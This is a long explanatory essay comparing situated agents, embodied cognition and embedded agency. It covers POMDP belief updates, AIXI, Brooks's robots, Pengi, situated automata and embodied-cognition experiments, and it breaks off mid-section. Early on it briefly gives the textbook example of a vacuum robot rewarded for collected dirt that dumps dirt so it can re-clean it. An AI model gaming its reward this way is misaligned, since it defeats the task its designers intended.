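# Embedded agency, embodied cognition and situated agents: what each assumes about agents and their environments

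## Agent and environment as two separate things

Situated agents, embodied cognition and embedded agency are three ideas about how an agent relates to its environment. The idea of situated agents comes mostly from robotics and AI, embodied cognition from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, and embedded agency from the mathematical theory of rational choice. The names sound alike, and people often use them interchangeably. All three ideas propose changes to the standard picture in AI, in which an agent and its environment are separate and only signals pass between them. That picture is a good one, and the proposed changes are hard to understand without knowing how it works.

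### The loop and the policy

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition covers nearly everything, including, as they point out, a pocket calculator that takes in "2 + 2 =" and displays "4". They mean the word as a tool for analysing systems, and they think that calling a calculator an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

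Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step, the robot senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can then move left, move right, suck up dirt, or do nothing. Suppose it starts on A and both squares are dirty. It observes "A, dirty" and sucks, observes "A, clean" and moves right, then observes "B, dirty" and sucks. This is the agent–environment loop, in which the agent receives an observation and acts, its action changes the world, and it receives the next observation.

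To make some courses of action better than others, a designer adds a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. Here it might be one point for every clean square at every time step, so the three actions above earn 1, 1 and 2. The designer has to choose the reward carefully, because if the robot is rewarded for dirt collected instead, it does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

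A policy is the rule that gives an agent's next action from its history of observations and actions. It can be written as a table with a row for every possible history. The vacuum cleaner has four possible observations, so there are $4^{10}$ sequences of ten observations, a little over a million rows. The rule "if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square" fills in every row, because it uses only the latest observation. According to Russell and Norvig, no policy has a higher expected score, provided that the designer knows the layout, the sensors are reliable, clean squares stay clean and moves are not penalized. If each move loses a point, the same policy does badly, because the vacuum cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares. A better policy stops when both squares are clean, which requires the vacuum cleaner to remember what it saw on the other square.

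A policy describes an agent's outward behaviour, so two machines with quite different internal workings can follow the same one. The textbook distinguishes the policy, which it calls the "agent function", from the program that carries it out on a physical computer.

The line between agent and environment can also fall inside a robot's casing. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto draw it there in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. They put a robot's motors, linkages and sensors outside the agent, along with an animal's muscles and skeleton, because they assign to the environment whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily. They also put the reward outside the agent, even if a chip inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to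 rewrite it at will.

The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. Where the boundary falls also depends on the modeller's purpose. A driver's actions could be presses on the pedals, torques where the tyres meet the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Calling the agent and environment "separate" means that the modeller has specified the signals between them and treats everything beyond those signals as the environment the agent has to deal with, not that the two are physically separate.

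### Acting without seeing everything

The robot on two squares always has a correct reading of where it is. For agents without that luxury the usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, whose standard presentation for AI is by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. It has six parts:

- $S$, the states the world can be in;
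- $A$, the actions open to the agent;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\Omega$, the observations the agent can receive;
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observation $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims for the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

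The agent never receives the state itself. It keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for each state, and updates it after every action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The agent uses its old probabilities to predict how likely each state is after its action, multiplies each prediction by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

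The vacuum cleaner is now in a corridor of four tiles, numbered from west to east, with its charging dock on tile 3. Its only sensor detects the dock, so the other three tiles look the same to it. It can drive east or west, and each move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. A wall at each end keeps it in the corridor. It starts on one of the three tiles without a dock and tries to drive east twice, then west, without finding the dock. The example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues, with a vacuum cleaner in place of their unnamed agent. Their figures cover the first two moves, and the last row applies their rule to the third.

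| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 (dock) | Tile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Drives east, no dock | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Drives east again, no dock | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |
| Drives west, no dock | 0.739 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.229 |

On the first move, the robot can end up on tile 1 only if the move fails, either from tile 1, where the wall stops it, or from tile 2. Each case has probability 0.333 × 0.1, and together they come to 0.067. Tiles 2 and 4 get 0.3 each. The dock would get the remaining 0.333, but the sensor has ruled it out, so the other three probabilities scale up to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45.

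After the second move, the most likely explanation is that the robot started at the east end and has been driving into the wall. A policy for reaching the dock now moves the robot west, which has a 68% chance of reaching the dock on the next move, compared with 22% for east. When moving west fails too, the probabilities shift to the far end of the corridor, because a robot on tile 4 would almost always have reached the dock, so it was probably never there.

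The belief state is all the memory this robot needs. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has computed it correctly, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state of the world, so a policy can map belief states to actions. They also don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do both.

The robot is uncertain only about its own position, though. It has a correct map and knows the failure rate of its wheels and the behaviour of its sensor. The state includes the position of its body but not the computer that updates $b$. In this model, the update takes no time, and a wheel slip cannot cause an error in it.

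### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, keeps the loop and takes away the map. It is an ideal agent that no computer could run, and it starts out knowing nothing about its environment except that some program generates it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

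In the last sum, $q$ is a program, one candidate for the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and a series of actions, $U$ outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The condition under the sum keeps only programs whose output matches both everything the agent has received so far and the possible future it is considering. Each of these programs gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more.

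The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle, $k$, to the last cycle of the agent's life, $m$. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent the planning. For each action it could take now, the agent averages over what the environment might send back, then chooses the best next action for each possibility, and so on down to cycle $m$. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it considers an opponent's moves where AIXI averages over chance outcomes. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action with the highest resulting value.

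Suppose the vacuum cleaner ran on AIXI, had one move left, and only two programs still fitted its history. In the first, ten bits long, moving east earns a reward of 1 and moving west earns nothing. In the second, twelve bits long, west earns 3 and east earns nothing. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for east and 0.6 for west, and the robot goes east. If it had tried east a cycle earlier and earned nothing, the ten-bit program would have been eliminated and the expected reward for west would now be 3. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration: an informative action raises the reward it can expect later, so it takes the action when the information is worth having and stops when it isn't.

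*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly, as the optimal policy in a mixture of all the environments $\nu$ in a class, $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$, where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight on each. By definition, no other agent gets more reward on average under those weights, but another agent may do better in any one environment.

The weights also matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that AIXI may never come to act optimally in its environment if its universal prior is badly chosen. Hutter had called AIXI complete, in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open, but these later results make that claim look too strong.

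Genewein and colleagues list AIXI's core assumptions: the environment is computable, simpler environments start out more probable, and someone has fixed a time horizon or a discount on later rewards. Other assumptions are easier to miss because they are implicit in the notation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is smart enough to hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing, and nothing that happens in the game can affect his brain.

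The screen and controller correspond to AIXI's fixed channels. In every cycle, everything AIXI does is an action $a$, and everything that reaches it is an observation $o$ or a reward $r$. Hutter imagines AIXI running Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO, with camera images and microphone input as observations, commands to the motors and loudspeaker as actions, and a reward that depends partly on the battery. The theory represents the robot's body only as these streams of symbols.

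The extra room in Alexei's head corresponds to AIXI's greater computing power relative to its environments. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is itself uncomputable because it has to weigh all of them. It therefore never considers a world that contains an AIXI. Genewein and colleagues count this as a real shortcoming, since AIXI can't represent itself as part of the environment or represent another AIXI it might meet there, though theorists have proposed repairs.

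The third assumption is that nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy. Every future action in the formula has a $\max$ in front of it, so AIXI plans as if it will still be choosing in the same way at cycle $m$. A real vacuum cleaner that falls downstairs may crack its processor, but AIXI can only model a fall as a series of bad observations and low rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from body. Demski and Garrabrant call any agent of this kind "dualistic".

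### Why theorists keep the line

No physical machine meets these conditions. Theorists still work with them, mainly because separating the agent from its environment gives "the best action" a clear meaning. If the agent is outside the environment, expected reward is a function of the agent's action, and the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. Most optimisation, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, is some variant of this procedure, and it needs a function to work on.

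The line also lets the same theory apply to very different problems. Sutton and Barto use actions, states and rewards to describe both setting the stirring rate of a vat of bacteria and controlling the motor voltages of a robot arm, though they allow that the framework may not usefully capture every problem of learning to make decisions. A theorist can prove a result about the three signals once and apply it to both problems.

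Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. No agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure. The practical results have been modest. Hutter reports that one scaled-down approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that the theory is not mainly what drives modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for an engine. Even Demski and Garrabrant, who use AIXI as a contrast to embedded agents, write that it makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they would like to understand agents inside the world equally well.

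Researchers on situated agents keep the loop between agent and environment and emphasize it, holding that competent action comes more from continuing contact with present circumstances than from a plan made beforehand. On the embodied view of cognition, the agent's particular body, which the standard picture counts as part of the environment, shapes the agent's thinking or partly constitutes it. Theorists of embedded agency drop the division between agent and environment and look for an account of rational choice that fits an agent which is a physical part of the world it models and changes.

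## Situated agents: acting on the here and now

The idea of situated agents grew out of trouble with robots that planned before they acted. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, set the pattern for these robots. Someone typed in a goal, such as pushing a block to a particular place. A camera on the robot sent pictures to a separate computer, which translated them into formal logic statements about where things were. A planning program, STRIPS, used the statements to produce a sequence of actions, which Shakey carried out.

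In his 1991 survey *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks attributes Shakey's success to the rooms it worked in. The walls were all one colour and carefully lit, with dark rubber baseboards that let the camera detect where the floor began. The rooms held only a few large blocks and wedges, and each block's faces had different colours so that the edges stood out. Robots that used Shakey's cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took one to five minutes per cycle, and sometimes longer. That delay is tolerable in a room where nothing moves, but in an office someone may walk into the robot's path before it has finished planning its route.

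Around 1984 several groups started looking for ways to build robots that could react as fast as animals and people. Rodney Brooks, who led one of these groups at MIT, called his robots situated because they deal with the "here" and "now" of their surroundings instead of with abstract descriptions. *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* (Kaelbling, 1993) defines a situated agent more broadly, as any system that has an ongoing interaction with a dynamic environment. Its examples are a mobile robot, a factory controller and software that schedules meetings.

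Under both definitions, an agent can be situated without a body, and Brooks gives the example of an airline reservation system. But only Brooks's definition restricts how the agent works internally, so a meeting scheduler that reasoned in formal logic would be situated under Kaelbling's definition but not under Brooks's. Much of the later argument about situated agents stems from this difference.

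### Pengi

Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote at MIT, plays a video game called Pengo. Spector summarises the rules in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and a bee that gets close enough kills the penguin. Both sides can kick blocks, and a sliding block kills any bee or penguin it hits.

Agre and Chapman (1987) accept that people make plans, but hold that underneath any planning a person is continually deciding what to do now. To make such decisions, their program Pengi starts with a visual system that can put six markers on things on the screen. A marker put on the nearest bee, for example, stays with that bee even if another comes closer. The markers' positions are the only information Pengi keeps from one moment to the next. A network of logic gates takes the markers as input and produces signals that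 a person might describe as "the penguin is moving" or "a block from the north is about to hit the penguin". Further gates combine these signals to produce candidate actions. If there is more than one, Pengi takes the one that ranks highest in a fixed order of priority.

Suppose the penguin is next to a block and a bee comes up on the other side of it. Some gates may output a signal to run away and others a signal to kick the block. If kicking has priority, Pengi kicks, and the block slides into the bee. Pengi then looks at the screen again, and only the markers carry over from the decision.

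Pengi represents a bee as "the bee on the other side of this block next to me", whereas a conventional program would name every object and store facts such as "block 213 is next to bee 23". Pengi's kind of representation is called deictic, the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. The same gates work for any bee, and Pengi never has to work out which bee it is dealing with.

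Spector compares this with a plan for escaping, such as working out the direction away from the nearest bee, running that way until the penguin hits a wall, and kicking through it. Pengi has two separate rules, one for running away when a bee is chasing the penguin and one for kicking through a wall when the penguin runs into it. During a chase, these rules make the penguin run and kick repeatedly, although neither rule specifies repetition, and the penguin stops running if the bee stops chasing it.

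Matthew Ginsberg objected that a system with a ready response to every situation would have to grow exponentially with the number of its sensors. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that this is true of arbitrary functions from sensor readings to actions, but that useful functions are not arbitrary. Ginsberg's reasoning would also make vision impossible, because a picture has so many pixels.

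To make the point, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks using spare blocks from other piles. With 45 blocks there are about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and Blockhead handles all of them with 152 logic gates and a few markers. It puts one marker on the block it has to copy and another on a spare block with the same letter. A third marker moves up from the spare block to the top of its pile. If the second and third markers are in the same place, the spare block is clear and Blockhead can use it. Otherwise it moves the top block to the table and checks again. It doesn't need to identify the blocks in the way, because it moves them all to the table regardless.

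Chapman called Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem, and its gate count makes it look more impressive than it is. Blockhead's visual system reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, and Pengi's receives icons instead of pixels, so neither program has to do the hard part of seeing. Chapman also conceded that Pengi can play only one game, doesn't get better with practice, and can't recognize some kinds of new situation.

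### Brooks's layers

Brooks's subsumption architecture divides a robot's control by task. It might have layers for avoiding obstacles, wandering and exploring, each connecting sensors to motors by itself, instead of separate modules for vision, planning and movement. Vera and Simon (1993), who criticize the approach, describe the lowest layer in *Situated Action*. Every second, this layer turns the readings from several sonars into a rough map of what is nearby. One small component stops the robot if the map shows anything straight ahead. Another treats each reading as a push away from the obstacle, adds up the pushes and, if the total is large enough, turns the robot to face directly away.

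The designer gets this layer working before adding the next. The exploring layer doesn't deal with obstacles, because the avoiding layer is still running underneath it. Higher layers can override messages in lower ones, and the messages are small numbers, typically eight bits long. Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, could head for a distant goal while avoiding people walking past, without keeping a lasting map of the room.

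In these robots, one action sometimes leads to the next by changing the robot's relation to its surroundings. Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* gives the example of Mataric's wall-following robot. One module steers towards the wall when the robot is too far from it, and another steers away when it is too close. Neither module contains an instruction to follow the wall, and someone who read them separately might not guess what the robot does.

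### What a register means

It is hard to say what a robot knows if it has no map and no sentences in its memory. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes the usual view, on which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that expresses the fact or sentences that logically imply it. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed an alternative, situated-automata theory, which looks at how the machine's internal state varies with the state of the world.

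Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, define a register as carrying the information that $p$ if $p$ is true in every possible state of the world in which the register has its present value. To put this in symbols, let $w$ be a possible history of the world, machine included, and let $w(a,t)$ be the value of register $a$ at time $t$. The information in a value $v$ is then the set

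$$M_a(v) = \{(w,t) : w(a,t) = v\}$$

This set contains every moment, in every possible history, at which the register reads $v$. Whatever is true at all of those moments is information that the register carries.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a front bumper, a rear bumper and a one-bit register wired to one of the bumpers. The register reads 1 when something presses that bumper.

| What is touching the robot | Register wired to the front bumper | Register wired to the rear bumper |
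|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Something in front | 1 | 0 |
| Something behind | 0 | 1 |
| Something in front and something behind | 1 | 1 |

With the wire on the front bumper, the register reads 1 in two of the four cases, and in both there is something in front of the robot. A 1 therefore carries the information that something is in front, but no information about what is behind, because the two cases differ there. If a technician moves the wire to the rear bumper, a 1 carries the information that something is behind. The register and the rule "reverse when the register reads 1" are unchanged, but the rule now drives the robot into obstacles instead of freeing it from them.

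The information a state carries depends on the robot's surroundings as much as on its wiring. In an empty flat, where only the walls are at bumper height, a 1 also carries the information that the robot has reached a wall, but it stops doing so once someone brings in a sofa. The definition also allows no exceptions, so if the bumper sometimes jams, however rarely, a 1 no longer carries the information that anything is touching it. Rosenschein and a student, Michal Irani, worked on a probabilistic version, but it made machines harder to assemble from parts, because a condition can be very likely given the state of one component and very unlikely given the state of another.

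The theory is also a method for building robots. The designer writes down what the inputs mean, how the world behaves, and what each register ought to mean. If the input is $u$ and the register now reads $v$, its next value should be

$$f(u,v) = R_a\big(S(M_{in}(u) \cap M_a(v))\big)$$

The intersection contains everything compatible with both the input and the register. $S$ gives what must be true one moment later, and $R_a$ picks the value of the register that best expresses it. This does much the same job as the belief-state update of the robot in the corridor. Here, though, a compiler does all the reasoning in advance and turns the result into a circuit, so every update takes the same short time.

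Wooldridge (1994), in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata*, quotes an example from Kaelbling. The designer states that it is raining whenever a certain bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for a bit that is on only when the ground is wet. The compiler produces a very simple circuit that stores none of these statements.

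Rosenschein and Kaelbling used their methods on a robot named Flakey, which drove around ordinary offices close to where Shakey's special rooms had been. They could prove Flakey's programs correct, but Brooks points out that such a proof depends on the designer's models of the sensors and motors. If a technician moves the bumper wire, a proof based on the old wiring no longer applies. Brooks also notes that compiling larger programs might take too much computation.

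### Letting the world do the work

These robots and programs can be simple inside because they rely on things outside them. In the philosophy of mind, this has become a general claim about thinking, called the embedding thesis. As Robbins and Aydede (2009) put it in *A Short Primer on Situated Cognition*, the thesis is that cognitive activity routinely exploits structure in the natural and social environment. Despite the similar name, the embedding thesis is a separate idea from embedded agency.

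Their main example is a 1994 study by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio of the computer game Tetris. Blocks of different shapes fall down the screen, faster and faster, and the player has to turn them so that they pack tightly at the bottom. Skilled players turn a block on the screen to see how it looks, which is more efficient than imagining it turned. Kirsh and Maglio called this an epistemic action, one that reveals information that would be hard to work out in the head. Supermarket packers do something similar when they sort the shopping into heavy, fragile and in-between groups before filling the bags, so that they needn't keep track of everything in memory.

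A POMDP can represent actions that gather information, but it doesn't explain why a Tetris player would turn a block just to see how it looks. The block is in full view from the start, and its shape determines how it will look after a quarter turn, so a player who could compute instantly and without effort would learn nothing from turning it. Turning it to look is worthwhile only because imagining the turn takes time and effort, and a POMDP doesn't include the time or effort an agent spends on computation.

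People also arrange their surroundings so that they have less to work out. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) propose treating the conventions and regularities that agents maintain through their own activity as part of the environment. A household that always clears the floor before its robot vacuum runs is maintaining such a regularity, and can manage with a simpler robot.

### Plans and symbols

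Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a related argument about people. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with an older comparison between two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, has a destination but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the route.

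Suchman claims that all action, planned or not, is essentially of the Trukese kind. Plans are vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will act. People use plans to think about an action beforehand and to account for it afterwards, but the plan does not determine the action's course. Suchman studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" help system, whose design assumed that users' actions reflect an underlying plan. The system was insensitive to its users' particular circumstances, which Suchman regards as a fundamental limitation.

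Herbert Simon was a leading advocate of the view that intelligence, in people and machines, consists of processing symbols. He and Alonso Vera object to a passage in which Suchman imagines a canoeist who plans a route down some rapids but, once in the water, abandons the plan and relies on skill. They reply that experienced canoeists would find this very odd, and that anyone who couldn't roughly follow the planned route would be foolish to set out. In their view, most plans are strategies for choosing each action in the light of current information, not fixed lists of moves.

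A strategy of that sort is a policy, and on this point the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Suchman denies that anything the canoeist draws up beforehand can settle the details of the run, while Vera and Simon defend rules that leave those details open until the canoe is in the water.

Their stronger argument rests on a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole pile to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Most programs plan the solution, but this one works out each move from the current position of the discs. It finds the largest disc that is not yet on the target peg. If other discs block the move, it takes the largest of them and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disc that is free to move. It moves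 that disc and starts again from the new position. With three discs, it starts with the largest, finds the middle one in the way, finds the smallest on top of that, and moves the smallest. If someone else moves a disc, the program carries on from the changed position.

The program stores no plan or model of the puzzle, so it behaves as a situated agent should, but it is made entirely of symbols. Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns. "The largest disc in the way" and Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me" are both symbols under this definition. They also count the numbers inside Brooks's robots as symbols, and call the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

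The journal *Cognitive Science* printed replies in the same issue, among them Agre (1993), in *The Symbolic Worldview*, and Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. In a third reply, *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) argues that the definition of a symbol system is so broad that it covers vending machines, cats and people, and is therefore little help to anyone trying to build a better robot. Clancey also thinks that the definition fails to distinguish two kinds of symbol, those like the words of a journal article, which mean something to the person reading them, and those like a DNA sequence, which means something to the biologist who treats it as a code but nothing to the animal that carries it.

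The bumper register is like the DNA in this respect. A 1 means "something is in front" to the designer, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling say they are concerned with what a machine's states mean to the designer. The register is still a symbol under Vera and Simon's definition, and nobody had proposed building robots without registers. Vera and Simon's argument works against the broader claim that situated agents have no representations, but not against the engineering claim that a robot can act competently without a full model of its surroundings and without searching through possible plans as it goes.

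For some tasks that claim is true, as Pengi and Allen show. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepts that a "startling amount of intelligent activity" needs no reasoning, but argues that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. Vera and Simon report that Chuck Thorpe's group built indoor robots similar to Brooks's, and that the group's robots failed badly outdoors. The group's driverless vehicle, Navlab, combined the two approaches. In one version, a neural network that had learned from a human driver kept the vehicle on the road. The network couldn't select a left turn to reach a destination, so a planner with a map took over at those points.

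Vera and Simon also mention that beginners at the Tower of Hanoi often solve it by looking and start to plan as they improve. This counts against the idea that skill always replaces planning, although the puzzle suits planning because the discs don't move while the player thinks.

### Agents made of software

Maes contrasts situated agents with earlier AI systems that depended on a human operator to notice a problem, describe it in the system's language, and carry out the answer. A situated agent has its own sensors and actuators, and it has to act in limited time and cope with unexpected events. Maes's examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a program that searches computer networks for data. Such agents can also use their environment as an external memory, for instance to track which tasks remain.

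Language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 that work in web browsers and code repositories fit Kaelbling's definition well. A coding agent reads some files, edits one, runs the tests and chooses its next step based on the errors, while other people or agents may be changing the same files. A chatbot that answers one question about a bug from a typed description is closer to the older arrangement, with the user as operator. Running a test to learn something the coding agent could have worked out by tracing the code is an epistemic action, much like turning the Tetris block. A to-do list the agent saves in the repository is external memory.

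Brooks's definition fits these agents less well, because they often write out plans and do much of their work through language. However, the files in a repository are a coding agent's actual environment, not a description of it, and editing them changes the program. Shakey's problem can still return in the agent's context, which is the text the model receives at each step. If someone changes a file after the agent has read it, the old version stays in the context, and the agent works from an out-of-date model of the repository. The situated remedy is to reread the file before editing it.

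### What the designer still decides

In all these cases, someone other than the agent has decided what counts as an observation and what counts as an action. Pengi receives icons and controls a penguin. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's compiler starts from the designer's statement of what the inputs mean, and a coding agent uses the tools its developers provide. Brooks remarks that the boundary between computation and the world is harder to draw in the new robots, because they rely so heavily on the world's responses to produce their results. But the sensors and motors are still fixed, and the agent–environment boundary stays where the designer put it. The environment has a larger role, though, because it can now store information and help solve problems as well as present them.

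Rosenschein and Kaelbling come closest to giving up the boundary between agent and environment, because their possible histories include the robot's registers along with the walls and the sofa. But the designer reasons about those histories, not the robot. The vacuum cleaner with the moved wire will keep reversing into things, and the theory does not require it to work out why.

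## Embodied cognition: what having a body contributes

An airline reservation system can be a situated agent without having a body. Embodied cognition is about what a body adds. In the standard picture, the body adds nothing special, since Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and an animal's muscles as part of the environment. Psychologists and philosophers who work on embodied cognition think this division between agent and environment obscures something about how people and animals think, and some believe it also obscures something a thinking machine would need.

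They do not agree on what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied cognition* (2011) calls cognition embodied when parts of an agent's body other than its brain play a significant causal or constitutive role in it. The "or" joins two claims of very different strength, and researchers use the same name for several others:

- The body influences thought, as when a person's posture affects how much they like a picture.
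- The body is part of what thought consists of, along with the brain.
- Thinking reuses the areas of the brain that handle movement and the senses, even when the thinker is sitting still with closed eyes.
- Words and other symbols get their meaning from bodily skills.
- The mechanics of a body can do work that a computer would otherwise have to do.

An engineer could accept that having legs reduces the computation a robot needs and still think it is a conceptual mistake to call the legs part of the robot's mind.

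### Causes and constituents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later entry, *Embodied Cognition*, uses a scone to explain the difference between influencing thought and being part of it. Baking powder and a hot oven both cause a scone to rise, but only the baking powder is also a constituent of the scone. Nobody doubts that the body at least influences thought, since a person without working eyes can't see. The dispute is about whether the body is ever a constituent of thought.

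One argument that thinking extends beyond the brain relies on coupling. Two things are coupled when the equation for how one of them changes contains a term for the other. The numbers of foxes and rabbits are coupled, for example, because foxes eat rabbits. Some researchers model the brain, the body and its surroundings with equations of this kind, and conclude that they form a single system to which thinking belongs. Adams and Aizawa call this a fallacy. They point out that a spinning bowling ball interacts with the surface of the lane, but the spinning does not extend into the lane. The encyclopedia's answer is that a part of a system needn't do what the whole system does, just as a neuron doesn't think although it is part of a brain that does.

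That answer deals with the bowling ball example, but it makes the conclusion less striking, because whether the body belongs to "the system" now depends on which system a scientist chooses to write equations for. Much the same is true of Sutton and Barto's driver, where the boundary between driver and environment depends on whether the modeller is interested in pedals or muscles. The same reasoning has led some philosophers to count notebooks as parts of a mind.

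### Thinking about a lake

The philosopher Susan Hurley called the traditional account of the mind the "sandwich model", with perception and action as the bread and thinking as the filling. On this account, thinking works on symbols that retain nothing of what the senses took in. A symbol for a lake would be like the word "lake", which neither looks nor sounds like one.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that thinking about a lake partly repeats the brain activity of earlier encounters with lakes. Visual areas respond somewhat as they did when the person saw water, and motor areas somewhat as they did when the person swam, but the brain suppresses the movement. If so, the concept of a lake depends on the thinker's senses and limbs, and a creature that couldn't swim would have a different concept of a lake.

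Robbins and Aydede distinguish online embodiment, in which thinking depends on exchanges between the brain and the rest of the body, from offline embodiment, in which it depends on the brain's sensory and motor areas even when no signals come in from the senses or go out to the muscles. Offline embodiment presumably requires only a working brain. Robbins and Aydede think "embodied cognition" is something of a misnomer, because most research under that name is about the sensorimotor brain, whether or not the body takes a direct part.

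The evidence for offline embodiment comes partly from brain imaging. When people read the word "kick", the brain areas that control kicking become active. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza offer a simple explanation in which this activity is a consequence of understanding the word, not part of its meaning. The reader understands the word, which brings leg movements to mind, and the thought of leg movements then activates the motor areas.

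Two other findings are harder to explain in this way. Magnetic stimulation of the motor areas can affect how well people understand such words, so the motor areas also have some influence on understanding. Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan asked people questions about animals while giving them something distracting to look at. The distraction made people worse at questions such as whether a swan has a beak, but not at questions such as whether a swan lays eggs. People seem to answer the first sort of question partly by picturing a swan. This is good evidence that visual areas help with visual questions, though the unaffected answers about eggs suggest that plenty of knowledge does not depend on those areas.

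### Three experiments

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from studies that pair a judgement with a movement. In 1993 John Cacioppo and colleagues showed Chinese characters to people who spoke only English. The participants pushed up on a table from underneath while looking at some characters, pressed down on the tabletop while looking at others, and did nothing while looking at the rest. The researchers counted pushing up as a positive action and pressing down as a negative one. The participants then rated how attractive the characters were, and gave the highest ratings to those they had seen while pushing up.

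If this result is right, moving an arm can change an attitude. This is a case of online embodiment, because the influence runs from body to mind and involves a real arm. But the arm movement may only affect the judgement without being part of it, just as an oven's temperature affects a scone without being part of the scone. The ratings would be the same in either case.

Mark Chen and John Bargh (1999) showed people words such as "love" and "hate" and had them pull a lever towards themselves or push it away each time a word appeared. Participants pulled faster for positive words and pushed faster for negative ones. Robbins and Aydede treat this as offline embodiment because the participants were responding to a word for love, not to anything lovable. The influence runs from the word to the movement. The study can show that reading a word prepares the body to act, but Mahon and Caramazza's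 explanation of "kick" would account for the result equally well.

In the third study, in 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether whole sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence implied, such as towards the body for "open the drawer". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, this action–sentence compatibility effect was 155 milliseconds on an average response time of about 1.8 seconds. Supporters of embodied cognition often cited the effect.

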